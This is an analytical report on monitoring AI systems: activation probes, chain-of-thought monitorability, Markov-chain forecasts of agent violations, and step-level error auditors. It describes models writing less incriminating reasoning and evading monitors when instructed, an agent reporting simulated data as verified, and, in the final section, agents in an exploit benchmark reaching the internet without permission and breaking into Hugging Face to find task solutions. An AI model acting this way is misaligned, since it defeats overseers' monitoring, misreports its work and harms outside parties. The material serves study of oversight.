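*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tested whether linear probes could use this time. The researchers divided the reasoning into segments, gave the probe the activations from the first few, and had it predict whether the final answer would be safe. They varied how many segments remained and concluded that early reasoning can predict the answer's safety. If the reasoning had 20 segments of 100 tokens each and the probe needed the first five, the alarm would come 1,500 tokens, or nearly 19 seconds, before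 the answer.

Some probes were trained specifically to predict from partial reasoning. Others were trained on complete reasoning and then applied to partial reasoning without further training, the same mismatch that caused many false alarms in the classifiers trained on whole answers. To work out a usable warning time, an operator would need to know a probe's accuracy and false alarm rate at each distance from the answer.

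The signal may exist even before the reasoning starts. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used linear probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a search engine. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes were over 90% accurate for both models on both tests, and over 95% in three of the four cases. Their accuracy then dropped significantly during the reasoning, so an operator can't assume that the last reading before the answer is the most accurate.

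The researchers also altered the activations to make a tool call more or less likely, and concluded that the early signal can influence the decision. But choosing a tool is simpler than writing a harmful answer. An error rate of 5 to 10% would also cause far too many refusals in ordinary traffic, though it might be acceptable for choosing which answers to send for a slower check.

*Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene and state what type of intervention they have chosen. When the untrained model stated the wrong type, a probe at the end of the reasoning matched the stated type in 40% of cases and the correct type in 20%. A probe before the reasoning matched the stated type in 26% and the correct type in 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the model constructs its stated explanation while it reasons. If a harmful answer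 takes shape in the same way, no probe can find it at the start.

### When the written reasoning reveals less

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning as text depends on the model writing down the relevant information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's longer safety document, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it for most lengths of output. Giving the monitor more text to read therefore doesn't remove the problem.

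OpenAI says its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to do so. It has found no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside unrelated text, and says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. For these reasons, the evasion results may not predict how Astra behaves in ordinary use. But OpenAI also found less incriminating information in its standard tests, according to passages quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An operator who relied on warning signs in an older model's reasoning text would have to measure them again for Astra, because they might appear later or not at all.

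Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern that other companies will extend Astra's reported design until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

Activation probes are less exposed to this problem because they don't depend on the model stating its intentions. Cunningham and colleagues also found that probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, and that combining them worked better than either alone. OpenAI concludes that it needs methods beyond reading the chain of thought, but its overview gives no results for activation probes on Astra. A classifier that reads the answer doesn't need the reasoning, so the output buffer still protects the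 reader when the earlier warning fails.

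## Predicting an agent's violation several steps ahead

A text classifier can wait for a dangerous sentence to appear, because the sentence itself does the harm. An agent can also do harm through a combination of actions that each look harmless. Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share the summary with a team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves them in a working file and sends an email that includes the raw data. A monitor could raise the alarm when the agent reads the emails, two steps before the leak, but it would need an estimate of how often runs that reach this stage end in one.

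Two monitors use records of earlier runs to estimate whether an agent will commit a violation several steps ahead. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes one for household robots and self-driving cars, renamed ProbGuard in the paper's current version. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes one for agents that do office and technical work. Both resemble the monitors used in predictive runtime verification, a branch of software engineering. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) explains that those monitors use a model of the system to reach a verdict from less observation.

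### From recorded runs to a forecast

Both monitors follow the same four steps:

1. Describe each moment of a run by a few facts that matter for safety, so that many different situations reduce to a handful of states.
2. Count how often each state follows each other state in the recorded runs. These shares are the transition probabilities.
3. Calculate the chance of reaching a violation from each state, either eventually or within a fixed number of steps, h.
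4. During a new run, look up the chance for the current state and raise an alarm if it exceeds the warning threshold.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

In one of Wang and Sun's examples, a simulated household robot must not run a microwave with a fork inside. The chance of eventually reaching this hazard is 0.04 at the start and rises to 0.34 once the fork is inside. With a threshold of 0.05, the monitor raises the alarm as soon as the robot puts the fork in, two steps before the hazard, when the robot can still take the fork out.

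SafetyDrift tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Data sensitivity has a five-point scale from none to credentials such as passwords, and the tool categories are reading, writing files, running code and using the network. These give 60 combinations, and twelve rules assign each one to one of five risk levels. Reading sensitive data is "mild", reading credentials is "elevated", and sensitive data combined with network use is "critical". If that last combination also includes an irreversible action, the level is "violated".

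In the customer feedback example, the agent moves from safe to mild when it reads the personal details. It stays mild when it saves them and jumps straight to violated when it sends the email.

### The average run and the early violations

Dhodapkar and Pishori had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 simulated tasks, between 5 and 10 times each. This produced 357 runs of 2 to 25 steps, with an average of 8.3. From 285 of these runs, they estimated the probability of each level after the next step:

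| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |

From elevated or critical, each step has a 0.07 chance of a violation, so the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.07, or 14.3 steps. The average wait from mild, m, follows from what can happen in one step. The run may stay mild and face the same wait again, become elevated and face a wait of 14.3 steps, or violate at once:

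m = 1 + 0.74 × m + 0.13 × 14.3

The solution is about 11 steps. An operator whose reviewer needs five steps might find that reassuring, but many runs violate much sooner. The chance within two steps is the chance on the first step, plus the chance of staying mild and then violating, plus the chance of becoming elevated and then violating:

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

The same calculation for longer periods gives the following shares.

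| Steps after reaching mild | Share of runs that have violated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 84% |

If stopping the agent takes more than two steps, an alarm at the mild threshold comes too late for about 24% of runs. Half the runs violate within six steps, but the average wait is much longer because 16% have still not violated after 20 steps. An operator should choose the threshold from the top rows of the table, since the average doesn't show the runs that leave no time to intervene.

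The figure of 11 steps also assumes that the agent never finishes its work, because SafetyDrift's chain has no state for a completed task. Every run in the model therefore violates eventually. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this conclusion applies only to agents that run indefinitely, and 171 of their 357 runs ended without a violation. ProbGuard's chain for the fork includes a finished state, so the risk at the start can be as low as 0.04. Leaving out that state distorts a five-step forecast less, but the forecast can still overstate the risk when an agent is about to finish.

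Pooling all the tasks causes another problem. Dhodapkar and Pishori calculate a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps from mild, but only 29.5% from critical, although critical is supposed to be worse. (The table gives 45% for mild because it uses rounded probabilities.) The explanation is that mild states occur mostly in tasks that usually end in a violation, while critical states occur in all kinds of task. Separate matrices for each category restore the expected order and show how much the categories differ:

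| Task category | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|
| Research and communication | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 56–67%, depending on the level |
| System administration and code debugging | Below 5% from any level |

SafetyDrift's monitor therefore needs to know the task category, and it uses that category's own matrix.

### SafetyDrift's test on 72 runs

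Dhodapkar and Pishori held out 72 runs for testing, 38 of which contained a violation. They compared SafetyDrift with three simpler monitors. The first raised an alarm whenever the agent used a network tool or ran code with sensitive data. The second used Claude Haiku, a language model, to classify each action as a violation or not. The third did the same but also gave Haiku the three most recent actions.

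| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, one action at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model with recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

For the violations it detected, SafetyDrift raised the alarm an average of 3.7 steps ahead, with most alarms coming 2 to 7 steps ahead. It caught 36 of the 38 violating runs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe ones. Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 83% to 99% for detection and from 5% to 27% for false alarms.

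Even so, SafetyDrift did far better than the alternatives. Dhodapkar and Pishori argue that a language model can detect that an agent has accessed sensitive data but can't quantify how likely that is to end in a violation. But the comparison was uneven. They asked Haiku whether an action was a violation, not whether one would occur later in the run. SafetyDrift also had statistics for each task category, which matter a great deal.

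### What the task category predicts by itself

The published counts for all 357 runs suggest a much simpler monitor.

| Task category | Runs | With a violation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start, and ignored everything the agent did afterwards, would have caught 180 of the 186 violating runs (96.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe ones (11.7%). SafetyDrift caught 94.7% of violating runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Dhodapkar and Pishori didn't test the simpler rule, but its figures follow from their counts.

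The match is even closer on the test set. Dhodapkar and Pishori chose its 72 runs so that each category and outcome had roughly the same share as in the full set. SafetyDrift flagged 36 violating runs and 4 safe ones, exactly the numbers in a proportional fifth of the communication and data-handling runs.

Dhodapkar and Pishori found the best balance at thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5. The forecast risk for a technical task stays below 5%, so it never reaches that range, while the risk for a data-handling task exceeds it at any level. Every communication run ended in a violation, so none could produce a false alarm. Only the data-handling runs could test whether the monitor can tell safe runs from dangerous ones, and it probably flagged all the safe ones. Confirming this would require results by category.

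Dhodapkar and Pishori also built a version of the monitor that uses the previous risk level as well as the current one. This version predicted the next level correctly 81.6% of the time instead of 75.3%, yet the monitor's detection and false alarm rates didn't change. They conclude that the extra memory has no practical benefit. But the category may decide nearly every alarm, in which case a better model of the steps couldn't change those rates much.

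The forecast still helps with timing. The category rule raises its alarm before the agent acts, so a reviewer would have to approve the task without seeing any of the agent's actions or watch it from the beginning. SafetyDrift lets the agent work until it reaches a mild state, and the reviewer can then see which data it has accessed. An operator could get some of the same benefit by requiring approval for outgoing messages in the two risky categories.

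Dhodapkar and Pishori split their data by run, and each task had several runs, so most test runs probably repeated tasks from the monitor's training data. A more demanding test would use new tasks, in categories where safe and violating runs are both common.

### Labels that ignore the content

SafetyDrift learns to predict labels that depend on which tools the agent used and how sensitive its files were. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps, and Claude Haiku labelled the rest. Neither method could check whether the agent had removed personal details before sending an email. An agent whose task is to read a confidential file and email a summary receives the label "violated" even if it does this perfectly. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

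It may be one reason that all 100 communication runs counted as violations, and it could also explain why two models produced such similar results. In a comparison of only 19 runs, Claude Haiku moved from mild to violated on 11.6% of steps and Claude Sonnet on 11.9%, and both violated in every communication task. Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest that the structure of the task matters more than the model. That is plausible, but any model that completes a task will get much the same score if the labels mostly record which tools the task requires.

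The rules also don't depend on the order of events. Suppose an agent sends a harmless email, reads a confidential file, then permanently overwrites a file on its own machine. It has used the network, accessed sensitive data and done something irreversible, so this would be a violation under the published rules even though nothing leaked.

A monitor that read the contents of each email could correct many of these labels, but it would need more computation per step. Until then, the 3.7 steps are a warning of a risky combination of tools and data, which may not be followed by a leak.

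### A point of no return that still allows a return

Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a "point of no return" if an agent in that state has a more than 85% chance of committing a violation within five steps. In communication tasks, the "elevated" state easily qualifies, but the "mild" state barely does, at 85.1%, and would not qualify if the threshold were 90%.

This differs from the term's usual meaning, because there is still time to prevent the harm. An agent in a mild state may have read the customer data but not sent it anywhere, so blocking the email would still prevent the leak. The 85% describes what happens if nobody intervenes, so it is a reason to act.

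At the 8 seconds per step in the earlier invented example, the 3.7 steps last about 30 seconds. That is enough for the automatic pause in that example, which needed one second of lead time, but not for the human reviewer, who needed 146. SafetyDrift can also act as a blocking check, because it evaluates an action when the agent proposes it.

Looking up the forecast takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond, but the monitor needs a language model to classify about 15% of actions. If each classification takes 588 milliseconds, as Haiku's checks did in the test, the average delay is about 90 milliseconds per step, which is short for an agent whose steps take several seconds.

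The warnings were more regular than the pooled matrix implies. According to the matrix, a run that has just become mild is more likely to violate on the next step than on any later one, but the most common warning in the test was four steps. This is possibly because agents tend to work in a fixed sequence, such as reading, drafting, saving and sending, which a model based only on the current level can't represent. The regularity helps operators, but it may not carry over to tasks with a different sequence.

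### Long warnings in simulated traffic

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard with Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a breach of traffic law. In the first version of their paper, they reported that ProbGuard predicted every violation, between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead. The longest warning came before a collision.

The current version adds the false alarm rates, measured on safe runs from six traffic scenarios. It also redefines the threshold as the chance of staying safe, so a threshold of 0.7 now means the alarm sounds when the risk of a violation exceeds 30%. The table puts both sets of results on the same scale.

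| Alarm when the predicted risk exceeds | Scenarios with a warning (first version) | Length of warning (first version) | False alarms on safe runs (current version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 of 7 | 0.77–38.66 s | 100% |
| 50% | 7 of 7 | 0.01–23.02 s | 75% |
| 70% | 1 of 7 | 0.35 s | 0% |

The pairing is approximate, because Wang and Sun may have retrained the models between versions. But the setting that produced the 38-second warning also appears to have raised an alarm on every safe run. Wang and Sun now consider the setting without false alarms the practical one. In the first version, the equivalent setting missed six of the seven violations.

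One scenario, a difficult left turn that ended in a collision, shows where the extra seconds come from. ProbGuard estimated the risk of a collision in three driving situations:

- 41.58% when the car was moving and no road user with priority was ahead
- 47.15% when the car was almost stationary and no such road user was ahead
- 56.78% when the car was moving and a road user with priority was ahead

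All three exceed 30%, so at that threshold the alarm sounds from the beginning, before any particular danger has appeared. The reported warning of 23.87 seconds is probably little more than the time the car drove before it crashed. At 50%, the alarm sounds only when a road user with priority approaches, and the warning shrinks to 1.76 seconds, which is a much better measure of how early ProbGuard detected the danger. That much warning might be enough for automatic braking at the low speed of a turn, but drivers in the takeover experiments needed an average of 2.72 seconds just to respond.

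The estimates are also high because of the scenario. Wang and Sun describe the left turn as a stress test, and a car on an ordinary road with nobody in its way doesn't have a 40% chance of crashing. An operator would have to re-estimate the probabilities from normal driving before choosing a threshold.

Each forecast takes about 0.1 seconds to calculate in the driving tests. To limit the load on the car's computer, Wang and Sun suggest running the monitor every 0.5 to 1 second. A danger that appears just after one check could then go unnoticed for almost a second, which is longer than the shortest useful warnings in the table.

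### The cost of stopping a household robot

In the household tests, Wang and Sun used a simulated robot controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini and gave it tasks that could become dangerous. They tried two responses when the forecast raised an alarm. In one, the system halted the robot. In the other, it gave the model a new prompt explaining the predicted risk and asking it to reconsider.

| Response | Alarm when the predicted risk exceeds | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
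|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halt | 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| New prompt | 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the 10% threshold, halting cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robot completed fewer than a fifth as many tasks as it did without a monitor. The new prompt cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the robot still completed 80.4% as many tasks. Per 100 runs, halting prevents about 38 unsafe outcomes and loses 49 completed tasks, while the new prompt prevents about 27 and loses 12.

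Some lost tasks are ones the monitor should prevent the robot from completing. One of Wang and Sun's examples is an instruction to heat a fork in the microwave.

An operator who wants fewer interrupted tasks could raise the threshold to wait for stronger evidence, or keep the early alarm and respond more gently. In this test, giving the new prompt at 10% led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than halting at 50%. TCAS traffic advisories also combine an early alarm with a gentle response.

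Giving the model a new prompt prevents unsafe behaviour only if the model changes its plan, so it suits mistakes better than deliberate evasion. At the same threshold, 14.07% of runs still became unsafe when the system used a new prompt, compared with 2.60% when it halted the robot.

The first version also compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces fixed safety rules without forecasting. With AgentSpec, 19.79% of runs became unsafe and the robot completed as many tasks as with no monitor. ProbGuard's new prompt reduced unsafe outcomes by a further 6 in every 100 runs, but the robot completed about 12 fewer tasks. Acting early was therefore safer here but not clearly better overall. It would be most worthwhile where the harm is severe or where a rule would detect it too late to stop it.

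### How many runs a forecast needs

A forecast's reliability also depends on how much data it is based on. In the current version of their paper, Wang and Sun calculate how many recorded runs would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that an estimated risk is within 10 percentage points of the true one. The driving monitor needs between 185 and 1,016 runs. The household monitor, for which they calculate a stronger guarantee, needs between 530 and about 100,000. Their tests used 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee doesn't cover the monitors they tested, as they acknowledge.

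A risk estimate from 30 runs is imprecise. If 6 of them end in a violation, the estimated risk is 20%, but the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. A monitor with a 30% threshold would raise no alert, but the operator couldn't be confident that the true risk was below the threshold.

SafetyDrift needs fewer runs per state because it has only five risk levels. Its accuracy at predicting the next level rose from 65.6% with 35 runs to 72.3% with 178, then levelled off at about 74%. But the rate of rare violations remains hard to estimate. Only 4 of the 90 system administration runs contained a violation, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, even assuming the runs are independent. The low forecasts for technical tasks are therefore based on only a few violations.

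Simple counting assigns zero probability to any move between states that never occurred in the recorded runs. Wang and Sun's household monitor avoids this by adding a small constant to the count for every physically possible move. For driving, this correction would have required an impractical number of runs to support the guarantee, because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. They therefore used simple counting for the driving monitor, which assigns zero probability to any dangerous move missing from its recorded runs.

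More data cannot correct a poor choice of states. Wang and Sun note that their guarantee doesn't cover a state description that omits something important, and SafetyDrift's description omits the content of an email. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the risk states from a language model's activations. Such states could capture distinctions that nobody thought to write into a rule, but an operator would find it harder to check what each one means.

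## Flagging an agent's decisive error as it happens

Unlike SafetyDrift, a monitor that reads the content of each step can look for the mistake itself. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do this for groups of agents that work together, such as one that writes code and another that tests it. After every step, this auditor reads only the run so far and outputs "continue" or "alarm". An alarm halts the run and identifies the step that contained the error and the agent responsible.

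The errors are mostly task failures, such as a wrong answer in mathematics or code that fails its tests, rather than safety violations. Zhang and colleagues call a run "safe" if it succeeds and contains no step whose correction would have changed the outcome. An agent that leaked a customer list while successfully completing its task could count as safe under this definition.

The auditor reads each step after the agent has completed it, so it can't warn before the error, as a Markov-chain forecast can. Even an immediate alarm leaves only the interval before the agent's next action. Suppose an agent enters a wrong figure in an invoice and emails the invoice five steps later. Halting the agent right after it enters the figure prevents the harm. If the error is the email itself, the alarm comes after the harm, and only a check that could block the email before it was sent would have prevented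 it.

### Which step was decisive

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Their formula selects the earliest step at which some correct alternative could have led to success, but their written explanation describes the earliest error from which no continuation could recover. The two can pick different steps. In an invented example, an agent has to find the town where a company started.

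| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to search news articles |
| 2 | Opens an article that mentions two towns |
| 3 | Mistakes the town of the head office for the town where the company started |
| 4 | Opens a page that gives the right town, but overlooks it |
| 5 | Submits the wrong town |

Most people would blame step 3. The formula selects step 1, because a different sound plan, such as checking the company register, could also have led to the right answer, and the formula does not require the replaced step to be wrong. The explanation in words points to step 5, because the agent could have noticed its mistake at any time before submitting the answer.

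The labels in the dataset follow neither version exactly. For runs that failed naturally, the language model GPT-5.4 read the whole run together with the correct answer and proposed candidate steps. It then checked each candidate three times. A candidate counted only if at least two checks found that the step existed, contained a substantive error, caused the failure and was the earliest to do so. Requiring a substantive error rules out step 1, so the labels probably come close to the ordinary judgement that picks step 3. A correction may still save the run after a decisive error in this sense.

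### Planted errors and two stages of training

The dataset contains 2,272 runs, of which 1,158 succeeded and 1,114 failed. There are 608 coding runs, 792 in mathematics and 872 in general tasks, mostly questions that require web searches. The runs are short, with an average of 11.5 messages. (Zhang and colleagues number every message separately, so one of their steps may contain only a tool's reply.)

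About two-thirds of the failed runs contain a planted error. Zhang and colleagues altered one step of a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. In one coding example, the test tool's output shows that all tests passed, but the planted message from the testing agent reports a bug in the code. The position of a planted error is certain, though planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. All the failed coding runs and most of the failed mathematics runs contain planted errors, whereas about two-thirds of the failed general runs went wrong naturally.

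The auditor is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the first stage of training, it practises on pairs of almost identical runs. The right answer is "continue" for the run that stops just before the decisive error and "alarm" for the run that includes it. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the model writes eight verdicts on the same run, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A verdict scores well if it correctly judges whether the run is sound or faulty, names a step close to the one labelled as the decisive error and identifies the right agent.

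The first stage rewards the auditor for answering "continue" right up to the moment before the error, so the auditor learns to recognise an error that has just happened and to predict that the run will fail if nobody intervenes. Zhang and colleagues describe this stage as teaching the auditor to anticipate risk, but it learns to anticipate only the consequence of an error.

### Fewer false alarms, but more missed failures

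The test set has 169 successful runs and 163 failed ones. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs: right step named | 97 | 88 | 62 |
| Failed runs: wrong step named | 28 | 54 | 82 |
| Failed runs: no alarm | 38 | 21 | 19 |
| Successful runs: false alarm | 4 | 73 | 145 |
| Exact-step score | 66.4 | 46.6 | 27.4 |
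| Average distance from the labelled step | 0.59 | 1.77 | 2.67 |
| Time per check | 1.0 s | 25.8 s | 3.6 s |

The exact-step score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of failed runs in which the auditor named the right step with the share of its alarms that named the right step. The published formula leaves out alarms on successful runs, but the scores in the table match only if those alarms are counted. The untrained model scored 21.1. The first stage of training alone raised this to 35.6 and the second alone to 50.4, so both contributed to the final score of 66.4.

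DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, detected more of the failures than AgentForesight, 142 compared with 125, and identified the right step almost as often. AgentForesight's advantage comes mainly from raising fewer false alarms, 4 compared with 73. At these rates, if 100 of an operator's 1,000 runs were going to fail, AgentForesight would halt 77 of those and 21 of the other 900, while DeepSeek would halt 87 and 389. Most operators would prefer AgentForesight, unless a missed failure would do serious harm.

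The comparison favours AgentForesight because the larger models were not trained on this dataset. Its lead over DeepSeek is also much smaller in general tasks, where most errors are natural (48.7 to 41.8), than in coding (78.9 to 49.3). AgentForesight may have learned partly to recognise the kinds of error that Zhang and colleagues planted.

On Who&When, a separate collection of failed runs with human labels, AgentForesight named the right step in 57.69% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 38.10%. These percentages match 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42, which suggests that each model's score covers only the runs it flagged. If so, AgentForesight found about as many errors as GPT-4.1 but left many more runs unflagged. Who&When contains no successful runs, so it can't show whether flagging fewer runs would have prevented false alarms.

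### The step named and the time of the alarm

The average distance of 0.59 steps measures how accurately the auditor locates the error, not how quickly it raises the alarm. The auditor can raise the alarm at step 9 and report that the error occurred at step 6, and only the 6 affects its score. In one of its false alarms, the auditor named step 10, but the result it cited first appears at step 11 in the published extract. The published measures don't include AgentForesight's detection latency, which is the delay between the error and the alarm.

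The average also includes a few large misses. Of the 28 wrong steps, 21 were off by one, so the other seven must have been off by about seven or eight on average. Some of the small misses are debatable. In one case, an agent was asked whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. It answered "Yes" at step 1 without looking it up, then repeated the answer at step 2. The label places the decisive error at step 2, but AgentForesight named step 1, which is arguably the better choice.

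Larger models often raised the alarm too soon. In a mathematics run with the decisive error at step 6, GPT-4.1 flagged step 3 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged step 4, although the agents could still have recovered at both points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models tend to react to the first step that looks suspicious. In a second example, Gemini flagged a harmless planning step and DeepSeek never raised an alarm. The paper presents this example as a success for AgentForesight, but it places the error at step 3 and AgentForesight's verdict at step 5, which is two steps late unless one of those numbers is a misprint.

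An agent's decisive error is harder to identify without seeing what comes next. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without that view on 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents. GPT-5.5 found the exact step where the decisive error occurred in 38.3% of runs when it read the whole run, but in 31.3% when it read step by step and committed to the first decisive error it identified. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 32.1% and 23.1%. Both models were told that the run had failed, which a live monitor wouldn't be.

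A slow check also uses up some of the warning time. AgentForesight takes one second per message, so pausing the agent for every check would add only about 12 seconds to an average run. DeepSeek would add about five minutes. If the agent didn't wait and acted every 8 seconds, DeepSeek's verdict on a step would arrive three steps later.

### When an error becomes visible

An auditor can flag an error only once the run contains some evidence of it. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled three moments in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each run and decided the final labels.

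| Moment | Median step |
|---|---|
| The decisive error | 7 |
| The last chance for recovery, judging by what the agent then did | 12 |
| The first observable sign of the error | 16 |

A sign such as a failed check appeared a median of about four steps after the agent's last chance to recover, comparing the median timing of each, though individual runs vary. A monitor that waits for such a sign is therefore often too late to help the agent correct itself. But "last chance" here means only that the agent didn't recover afterwards. An operator can usually restart a coding task or supply the right instruction, so the operator may still be able to rescue the run much later, or at any time.

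Evidence of an error often exists before the run fails. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs, nearly all from Who&When, and trace each failure to the first fault that led to it. In the Who&When runs, the fault appeared after a median of 18% of the run, and the failure followed a median of 5.5 steps later. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 of those, the contradicting evidence was present when the error occurred, so a monitor could in principle have raised an alarm at once.

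The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). Four responses removed part of the faulty belief or plan, but none removed all of it. Typically, an agent noticed that it was repeating itself and chose a different next action, but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

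These figures probably make detection look less useful than it is. Runs in which an agent noticed an error and fully corrected it would probably have succeeded, so they would not be in the sample. Contradictions also occur in runs that go well. In one of AgentForesight's false alarms, a tool reported that 13 did not equal the expected 11, and the checking agent then recalculated and correctly reached 11. A monitor that halted every run at the first contradiction would stop many runs that would have succeeded.

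No one has checked Claude's labels against independent human annotation of the same faults. However, in 59% of 88 Who&When runs, Claude's label falls within one step of the human label for the decisive step. Claude chose an earlier step in 37 runs, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and a later step in 11.

### Why early errors are hard to locate

Planning errors are particularly hard for an auditor to spot because nothing has contradicted them yet. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) presents a tool that looks for the decisive error in a coding run after the run has failed. In tests on 102 runs averaging about 52 steps, the tool found the exact step in only 19 to 26% of cases when the error was in the first 20% of the run, depending on the language model it used. For errors in the middle of the run, it found the exact step in 54 to 57% of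 cases.

If an agent misunderstands the task at the start, all its later steps may be consistent with that misunderstanding, so the run shows no visible change from good work to bad. The tool tends to select the step where the consequences become obvious. Of its wrong answers, 81% were too late, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. The tool could read the whole run and the failed test. A live monitor would have neither, so early planning errors would probably be even harder for it to identify.

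This is compatible with the finding that most failed runs contain contradicting evidence. The evidence may appear well after the error, and a monitor can recognise that something is wrong without knowing where it began. That is enough to pause the run, but somebody has to find the original mistake to repair it, or the agent may continue from the same false assumption.

Some decisive errors come late. In the search runs that Liang and colleagues studied, 45.9% of the critical errors fell in the final third. Even so, the agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the error. In a quarter of the runs, the agent had retrieved material that contained the correct answer word for word but didn't use it properly.

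A monitor can also predict only whether a run will fail, without locating the error. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained such a monitor in *PrefixGuard*, using only each run's final outcome as a label. They set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs should trigger it. Across four sets of tasks, the monitor caught 56 to 93% of failing runs on average, and its first alarm came with roughly 15 to 39% of the run left.

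Huang and colleagues can set how many steps ahead the monitor looks for failure. A longer horizon produced earlier alarms but caught fewer failures in some tasks. They caution that the horizon does not guarantee a warning of that length. A monitor set to predict failure within the next ten steps may raise an alarm only two steps before the end.

### Repairing the run after the alarm

In a random sample of 30 coding runs from the *TrajAudit* test, people replaced the faulty step with a corrected one and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded. This shows that a good correction at the right step can save a run, but not that only a correction at that step would have worked.

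Automatic repairs were much less successful in the search tasks. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6 and tried several ways of recovering them:

| Response | Failed runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| Start again from the original question | 9.4% |
| Return to the suspected step and ask the agent to reconsider | 5.6% |
| Return to the suspected step with specific instructions for the repair | 17.4% |

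A general request to reconsider worked less well than starting again. Liang and colleagues suggest that the agent kept following its earlier reasoning, which a fresh start discards. With a smaller model, the general request and the fresh start had almost the same success rate, and specific instructions again did best, at 10.3%. An operator who pauses an agent without knowing what went wrong may therefore do better to restart the task, if the agent has not already done something irreversible.

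## The warnings before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

SafetyDrift gave a few steps of warning in its test. In 2026, OpenAI had more than six weeks of warning but still didn't prevent its agents from breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off, to measure the upper limit of its models' abilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal package service. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI and Hugging Face both believe the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks.

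### Three warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI reconstructed the events in a technical report. The last column shows the number of calendar days until 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date | Signal | Response | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None described | 46 |
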